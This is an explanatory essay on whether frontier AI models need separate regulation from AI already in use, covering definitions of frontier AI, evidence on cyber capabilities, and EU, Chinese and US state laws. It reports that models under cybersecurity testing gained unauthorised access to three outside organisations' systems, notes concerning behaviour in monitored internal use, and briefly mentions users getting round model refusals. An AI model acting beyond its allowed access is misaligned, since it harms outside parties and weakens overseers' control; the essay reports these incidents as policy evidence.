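# Frontier AI and the AI already in use: why they may need different rules, and how to draw the line

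## What is frontier AI, and what is the rest?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place special duties on the companies that train such models. The rest of AI is a much larger field that includes credit scoring, fraud detection, hiring software and medical imaging. The rules that cover it are often older than the technology. They include consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law, as well as banking and medical regulation. People disagree about whether frontier AI should have separate rules. Those who think it should also disagree about where to draw the line, partly because they mean different things by "frontier".

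### A credit model and a frontier model

From 2014, Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, used AI underwriting models in a three-stage process, with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The models were used for eligibility, loan terms and pricing, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, which alleged that Earnest had done too little about the risk that its models would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants more than others.

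Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a large language model. It takes in text and images and produces text, including computer code and commands to other software. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in testing before release, the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that when an engineer asked for an operating system, the model started 1,000 agents (copies that work on their own with software tools), which finished the job in about eight days. These examples show roughly what the best general-purpose models can do in late 2026. The models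 carry out open-ended technical work that lasts for days, and anyone can buy access to them.

The lender knows what its model is for before anyone trains it, so it can list the likely failures in advance and test for them, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups of applicants. The developer of a frontier model cannot draw up a complete list. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how a statute might word the category, says the uses and abilities of these models are hard to predict before development and not always knowable straight after it.

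Frontier AI also has fewer makers than other AI. The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were already using AI. Only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the broadly trained, adaptable kind that includes Fable, and about a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, each from a different laboratory. A regulator could meet all seven developers together, but not everyone who builds or buys a credit model.

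Frontier AI and other AI also raise different worries about harm. A bad credit model harms people one application at a time, through a refused or overpriced loan, and Massachusetts could pursue Earnest under consumer protection and fair lending laws it already had. For frontier models, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for the international meeting at Bletchley Park, named two worries: misuse, as when a model helps someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose aims do not match those of the people in charge. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other processes, but accepted that AI "both at the frontier and not" can cause them. A lender could use Fable to sort loan applications, for example, and the result could be just as unfair as anything from a purpose-built credit model.

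### Models, systems, developers and deployers

Laws in this area give different duties to different parties, so it helps to know which part of the technology each party controls. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear in many of them. For today's neural networks, they propose that the *model* is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture (the design that determines how the computer combines those numbers with an input). The *system* is the model plus everything around it, including at least an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs.

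Anthropic's November release shows the difference between a model and a system. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two systems built on the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has safeguards that block most research questions in biology and many in cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Anyone assessing what a member of the public could do with the model therefore has to look at the safeguards too.

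A *developer* trains a model, and a *deployer* puts a system built on a model to use. A bank that trains its own credit model and runs it on its own customers is both. With a general-purpose model, there is usually a chain of companies. The developer trains the model once, at great expense, and keeps it running in data centres. Other companies write software that sends requests to the model over the internet and gets answers back. They add their own instructions, data and screens, and sell the result under their own names. One example is Basis, a start-up that makes AI for accountants. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Basis tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release and found that its average time for long accounting jobs fell by half. An accountant who uses a product like that may never deal with OpenAI.

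In this way a single model can end up inside thousands of products. The EU's AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a model has a high impact on the European market. A fault in the model can surface in many of those products at once. British financial regulators have a related worry. Their AI Consortium, a forum of officials and firms, is studying the sector's reliance on a few outside model providers, as well as the use of AI in credit assessment, as Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports. The bank's credit department and the frontier laboratory in the two examples above are more closely connected than they appear.

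Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why courts and regulators need to know whether a problem is in the model or in the product built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed only the service, so any personal data the model had absorbed in training was probably still there.

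### Two meanings of "frontier"

In the summer of 2023 two Washington research organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), held workshops on how a law might define frontier AI. Toner and Fist, who wrote up what they took from the discussions, separate two ideas that people tend to run together:

- Frontier models are those at or beyond the current cutting edge. The group can be "thin", with only models of unprecedented ability or scale, or "thicker", with some that are a little behind. Either way it moves as the field moves.
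- Frontier models are those above some level of risk. The level stays where it is, and a model that is above it remains above it however old it gets.

Defining frontier AI by how close it is to the most advanced systems better fits the ordinary meaning of the word. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, for instance, includes anything within a year of the best. Defining it by danger better fits the reason for having rules, since people worry about the danger and not the novelty. Anderljung and colleagues, in the main proposal for frontier regulation at the time, defined frontier models by their potential for dangerous capabilities.

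OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how a model can stop being frontier AI in the first sense but remain so in the second. In early September the company began to release GPT-6 Astra, which met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework for rating dangerous abilities. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which by its account does better at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had been on the thin frontier for about eleven weeks. Its rating stayed the same after the new launch because the model itself had not changed. A law built on the first meaning would eventually stop covering GPT-6 Astra, while a law built on the second would cover it for as long as "Critical" abilities counted as dangerous.

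Models can also be at the cutting edge without being thought especially dangerous. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Six months later, when Fable's safeguards block a question about biology or cybersecurity, the system passes the question to one of two later models in the same series, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic thus treats models *newer* than the May frontier as the cautious choice for its most sensitive questions. (Someone might reply that Anthropic has simply grown used to the risk, and it is hard to tell from outside.)

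The two meanings diverge widely over several years. In 2023 the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples of the frontier. No model from that year is close to the frontier now. But more models keep crossing any fixed line. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a set amount of computing power. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had crossed that line by June 2025, and Epoch projected that 357 would by 2030. That is too many for all of them to count as frontier models in the first sense.

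The UK government's definition of frontier AI for the Bletchley summit covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". "Today" could mean the day the definition is read, in which case the threshold rises as models improve, or it could mean October 2023, in which case the threshold is fixed and a great many current models meet it. This ambiguity did no harm in a briefing for a two-day meeting, but it would be a serious flaw in a statute.

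Toner and Fist favour the moving frontier as the more feasible basis for regulation. They are most concerned by how little anyone knows about where general-purpose models are heading, and they think governments should begin by getting a better view of the newest ones. That seems right for rules meant to gather information. It is less convincing for rules meant to keep a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it, because an old model with that ability is still useful to them. Specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't fit either meaning of "frontier" well, because an advanced version could be dangerous without being general-purpose. The UK government included some narrow systems in its summit for this reason, while Toner and Fist leave open how to treat them.

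### Advanced and in use

"Frontier" describes how capable or risky a model is, while "deployed" describes whether people are using it, so a model can be both. Fable 5.2, for example, is a frontier model that Anthropic sells directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Earnest's underwriting models were also deployed, but they were far from the frontier.

Companies also use advanced models that no customer can buy. Deutscher reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic used an unreleased model to produce its first computer-checkable version of the Fermat proof, a job that took 11 days. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies may also use such systems in-house to moderate content or analyse data about their users. If a law's duties begin when a company places a product on the market, it is unclear whether they apply to these internal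 uses.

A model can move quickly from one group to the other. In May 2026, Sexton wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organisations because of the models' capabilities in cyber attack and defence. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model in the same class as the restricted ones for general use, with safeguards that route some questions to a weaker model. The companies' own labels do not settle which models are frontier either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "our new frontier model" and presents Sol as the one for everyday work, but both meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

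"AI already in use" therefore includes frontier models from the day of their release, so both sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a bank built its loan assessments on Fable, Anthropic would have to meet any duties the law places on frontier developers, and the bank would still have to obey the law on lending. Toner and Fist describe large cutting-edge systems as a small fraction of the AI in service, and add that many harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems.

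### What a rule can attach to

A lawmaker who wants to treat some AI differently needs a test for who is covered. The test can be based on a property of the model that is fixed by training, such as the computing power used, on what the model can do, on the company that makes it, or on how people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses nearly the same four categories, though it counts computing power as a kind of cost, and it gives a parallel from older regulation for each.

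| What the rule attaches to | Example for AI | Older parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The model | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training (EU AI Act) | US air-quality permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| Its capability | Results on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
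| The company | Number of employees | Partial relief from US injury record-keeping for firms with ten workers or fewer |
| The use | Number of commercial users, or use in decisions about jobs, housing or health | Stricter EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

The four become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, because it has to budget for it. Test results are available only once the model exists, and users can be counted only once people start using it. This timing limits what each kind of rule can require. For example, a developer that learns only after release that a rule covers its model can hardly go back and choose its training data more carefully.

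## Why might the most advanced AI need rules of its own?

Most AI rules take effect when someone uses AI in a sensitive area, such as lending or medicine. Supporters of separate rules for frontier AI think this is too late for some risks, because a very capable model could do serious damage if used by someone no regulator supervises, or while its developer is still testing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known version of this argument. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some worked for firms the rules would bind.

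### The argument in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues thought that separate rules for each sector would be useful but would miss some of the most severe risks. They gave three reasons:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, sometimes improve abruptly. (Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the authors acknowledge.) Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users go on finding new abilities after release through better instructions, extra training or added tools.
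- Misuse of a released model is hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users find wordings that get round the refusals. Many abilities are also harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A company and a propagandist may both want persuasive text.
- Abilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. Other people can download a model, steal it or build their own version. Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

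Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and by the time someone discovers it, copies of the model may be beyond the developer's control.

The authors proposed three "building blocks" for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards and updating them often, involving companies, outside experts and civil society. The second is visibility for regulators, through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to make companies comply, which could range from voluntary certification to a regulator that can impose fines, or even a licence required before training or releasing a model. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk work and thought they might be excessive for the models of the time, which did not yet appear to have severely dangerous abilities. Their argument was a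 forecast, which can now be compared with three years of evidence.

### Did dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly?

The best evidence on unexpected abilities comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A rule based on the model's intended purpose would have missed this skill.

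In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges in the institute's own tests. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full takeover, and it did so in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

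AI's hacking abilities have improved faster than people who followed the field expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend.

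Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a large jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of known flaws. It combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The model's advantage in *finding* flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so much of the rise could come from people searching harder. The start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

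This supports a moderate version of the first premise. Someone who had extended the trend line in early 2026 would have expected a model this good at writing exploits by about November, and it came in April. Seven months is a short time for a legislature but a long one for the people who have to repair software. On the other hand, Anthropic discovered the ability before release, by testing, so the case does not show that dangerous abilities go undetected. AISLE's result is more worrying in that respect. If it holds up, part of the skill was already in models that anyone could download, and few people had looked for it. (Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than discovering one, so the result may mean less than it seems to.)

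### Did misuse and spread prove hard to stop?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that it had little confidence in its safeguards at the time. It gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws first. It said it needed better ways of detecting and blocking dangerous outputs before any wider release, and that it would try them on a less dangerous model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and join them into a complete one.

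Fable 5 brought a model of the same class to the public. By October, four months later, Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals and blocked less for those who qualified. These controls work because Anthropic keeps the model on computers it controls or has contracts for, and can refuse a request or close an account.

Nobody can do that for an open-weight model. Once the parameters are public, users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model in private, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones faster. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks it did about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026, and on longer simulated attacks about as well as one from November 2025.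 That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier measurements. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. That measure differs from AISI's, but the third premise looks stronger now than it did then.

Governments have begun to react to particular releases. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the parameters of its model Kimi K3 within two weeks of launching it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking abilities and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

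The rapid spread of advanced AI abilities strengthens the argument that they are a problem, but it also makes restrictions on the first developer less useful. If other developers match an ability in six months, those restrictions give society only about six more months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, according to SC Media UK. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that these agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities away from malicious users.

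Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if millions of people could one day afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and to defend against attacks. That has not happened yet, since the models that are catching up still come from specialised companies. Even so, a rule that restricted release and did nothing for defence would waste most of the time it gained, because a delay of a few months is much more useful if people spend it fixing the software that attackers would target, as Anthropic's partners were meant to do.

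### Risks before anyone buys the model

Laws on the use of AI normally apply only once someone is using a model, but some of the risks arise earlier. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies often use their models internally first. They drew a comparison with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them.

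The evidence for this kind of risk is now fairly direct. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review before letting it do more autonomous work inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions that were never released to the public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports separately that models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, and that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. A rule that applies only once a model is sold or has a customer would have come too late in both cases.

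Customers also have little control over the models they use. A bank that rents a model over the internet can check its answers, but cannot inspect the training data or change the parameters. Only the developer can correct a fault in either, and the correction then reaches every product built on the model. Anderljung and colleagues thought small companies would benefit from being able to build on a model that someone had already checked.

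Another reason for separate rules is that frontier AI has few developers, which makes regulators' work easier as long as training remains expensive. Toner and Fist observe that a rule aimed at models costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train would exempt smaller developers automatically. Critics reply that special rules may protect the largest firms from competition. A regulator's ability to supervise seven companies easily would not justify doing so if their products were no more dangerous than anyone else's.

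### Rules that produce evidence

Another argument for separate rules starts from how little governments know. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI companies hold much of the information that would help governments decide, including test results and records of incidents inside their laboratories.

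Governments could start with rules that produce information. Toner and Fist suggest a register of frontier models, which would require developers to tell the government how much computing power a model used, how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities, and what security protected it. They thought the United States could set this up in 2023, even though there was not yet agreement on which tests or safety measures to require. Singer and colleagues see California's frontier law as a version of this idea, in which companies choose and publish their safety practices and public bodies check their claims.

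*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that governments should count as evidence not only harm that has already occurred but also simulations, testers' attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. It also recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, and notes that existing regulators might be able to deal with many of the problems this system reveals without any new powers over AI.

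I find it harder to object to reporting duties than to licences, because they do much less harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

### Why judge most other AI by its use?

For most other AI, a regulator learns more from where it is used than from the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do this when they suspect sepsis, so in the test data the tool was partly detecting diagnoses they had already made.

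To find the mistake in this tool, someone had to know how hospitals treat sepsis and try the tool on patients whom doctors had not yet diagnosed. Measuring the tool's general abilities, or the computing power behind it, would not have revealed the problem. Deciding how many missed cases are tolerable also takes medical knowledge. This is why supporters of use-based rules want health regulators to judge medical AI and financial regulators to judge credit models.

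Existing law also often covers the harm, as it did in the Earnest case, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already supervises medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors have extensive rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Even Anderljung and colleagues would use more targeted laws for narrow but dangerous models, such as one designed to find toxic molecules. Developers of such a model know what it does, so they are easier to hold liable.

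The table compares the sepsis tool with a general-purpose frontier model that turns out to be good at hacking. The sepsis tool's duties illustrate what a use-based rule could require. The frontier model's duties follow the standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

| Stage | Sepsis tool | Frontier model with hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The vendor chooses data that doctors will have before a diagnosis | The developer predicts the model's abilities from smaller versions and protects it from theft |
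| Before release | The vendor shows that the tool works at hospitals that did not supply the data | The developer tests for dangerous abilities, and outside experts check its work |
| At release | Each hospital tries the tool on its own patients before doctors rely on it | The developer decides who gets access, checks their identity and limits what they can do |
| In use | The hospital reports missed cases, and the vendor corrects the tool or withdraws it | The developer repeats the risk assessment, perhaps every three months, and tightens access if the risk has grown |

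The hospital has duties at two of the four stages because it can see things that the vendor cannot, including its own patients and how its doctors respond to alerts. In the other column, the developer has every duty, and two of the stages come before anyone outside the company has used the model.

Under this scheme, a developer that found severe risks along with some safe uses would have to restrict access. If it was not confident enough that it could control the risks, it would have to withhold the model. Mythos Preview would probably have required restricted access in April, and Anthropic's restricted release was close to what the scheme recommends. The main reason to want a legal duty is that Anthropic made that choice itself, and another company with the same test results might have chosen differently.

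### The "normal technology" objection

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that advanced models are a special kind of technology. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. New methods may arrive suddenly, but companies must still turn them into products and organisations must learn to use them, which takes decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They think risks come mainly from deployment, and that slow deployment gives regulators time to respond. They also argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

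On misuse, they agree with Anderljung and colleagues that safeguards inside a model are easy to get round, and they doubt that anyone can fix this. Their example is *phishing*, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for fraud or marketing, because only the criminal knows the plan. The best defences are therefore outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would rely on checks on orders of dangerous materials.

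They also think that limiting who can have powerful AI would do harm. The limits would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper. Many products would depend on a few models with the same weaknesses, and defenders would lose access to useful tools. Licences also raise a problem of legitimacy, because the state would be restricting people's freedom because of fears that reasonable people reject.

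The claim about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and banks, but much less so for criminals. Hospitals adopt new technology slowly because they are careful and the law requires them to be, whereas a gang of hackers can use a model on the day it comes out. The claim also has little bearing on accidents inside a laboratory, where the developer uses the model before anyone has decided to adopt it. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during the kind of early testing meant to reveal bad behaviour safely.

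Phishing also favours the objection as an example, because a polite email is harmless in itself. A working program for taking over other people's computers is more obviously dangerous, although security testers write those too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can search their own software first. Mythos Preview did help defenders do this. But Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The defenders' advantage may depend on getting access first, which a restricted release can give them. Open-weight models are catching up quickly, however, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no restriction will last long.

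*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison with earlier technologies. It argues that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it, though it says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway. A single model cannot settle this dispute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. By the same reasoning, an impressive model such as Mythos Preview does not refute them.

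The two sides disagree less in practice than in philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to concentrate on use, but they make an exception for transparency, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are most of what Anderljung and colleagues meant by visibility. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose regulation in general, and according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a defence outside the model.

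They disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. This became a practical question in May 2026, when the US administration responded to Mythos Preview by proposing mandatory vetting before release, similar to the FDA's approval of new medicines. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* calls the instinct understandable but treats the weak defences of critical infrastructure as the bigger problem.

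## How do current laws separate the two?

The European Union's AI Act contains both sets of rules, in separate chapters. American states have passed separate laws. Two federal proposals from 2026 would use a similar division to decide which subjects Congress takes over and which it leaves to the states.

### The EU's two sets of duties

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law.

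The act regulates uses of AI by banning some practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and placing duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples of such purposes. The *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A European bank that used AI to score loan applicants would be a *deployer*, and would have to follow the provider's instructions, have competent staff supervise the system, and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

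For models, the duties fall on the provider alone. Every provider of a general-purpose model must give technical information to the companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The rules are lighter for open-weight models. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Unfair lending is not on that list, so a bank's customers depend on the high-risk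 rules and older law.

### Why the frontier rules came first

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

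The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on the same day. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU therefore began enforcing the chapter it had added late before much of its original plan took effect.

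One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official European standard, so companies wanted to see the standards before the duties began. The Commission requested them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. General-purpose models have no such standards. The Commission instead points their providers to the code of practice, a practical guide that does not carry the same legal presumption.

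The delay matters most for systems that reach the market before the new dates. The high-risk duties will apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender could buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years, subject to data protection and discrimination law but never to the high-risk duties. Older general-purpose models have no comparable exemption, and their providers have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

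### Who enforces the EU rules

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive power over most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

If OpenAI sold a CV-sorting tool in Europe that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority would supervise a start-up that built the same tool on the same model. Both tools would have to meet the same requirements for high-risk systems. Exceptions to the AI Office's supervision include regulated products, critical infrastructure and many systems that banks provide, so a bank's national financial supervisor would normally oversee the bank's own credit model.

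For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can send inspectors into business premises, copy records and order a company to give access to its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

The two sets of duties also overlap when a company builds a high-risk product on someone else's AI. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring tool, it becomes the provider of the new system. The chatbot's maker must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception could matter a great deal, because a developer can put such a restriction in its terms of use.

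Britain has mostly left AI already in use to existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, while AISI tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it publicly. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures set no compute threshold, so a public chatbot can be subject to requirements that don't apply to a much more capable internal model.

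### The frontier laws of three American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

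The three laws define a frontier model in nearly the same way, as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one, according to the California Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year. A company can therefore become a frontier developer before it has a finished model or a customer. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

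The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the duties. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it protects its model's parameters from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risks. California also requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which covers part of the pre-release period that concerned Anderljung and colleagues.

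Under these laws, a developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state can seek a fine if the developer does not follow it. The laws do not set up the licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered.

New York first planned to go further than California. Maldonado reports that the RAISE Act originally had a test based on $100 million of computing costs and covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording. Some differences remain:

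- California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.
- New York and Illinois require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.
- Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

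Under the state laws, most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death, an injury or loss of property. If thieves copied a model's parameters and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report the theft, even though the thieves could keep using the model. This is a weakness in laws whose main purpose is to give governments early information.

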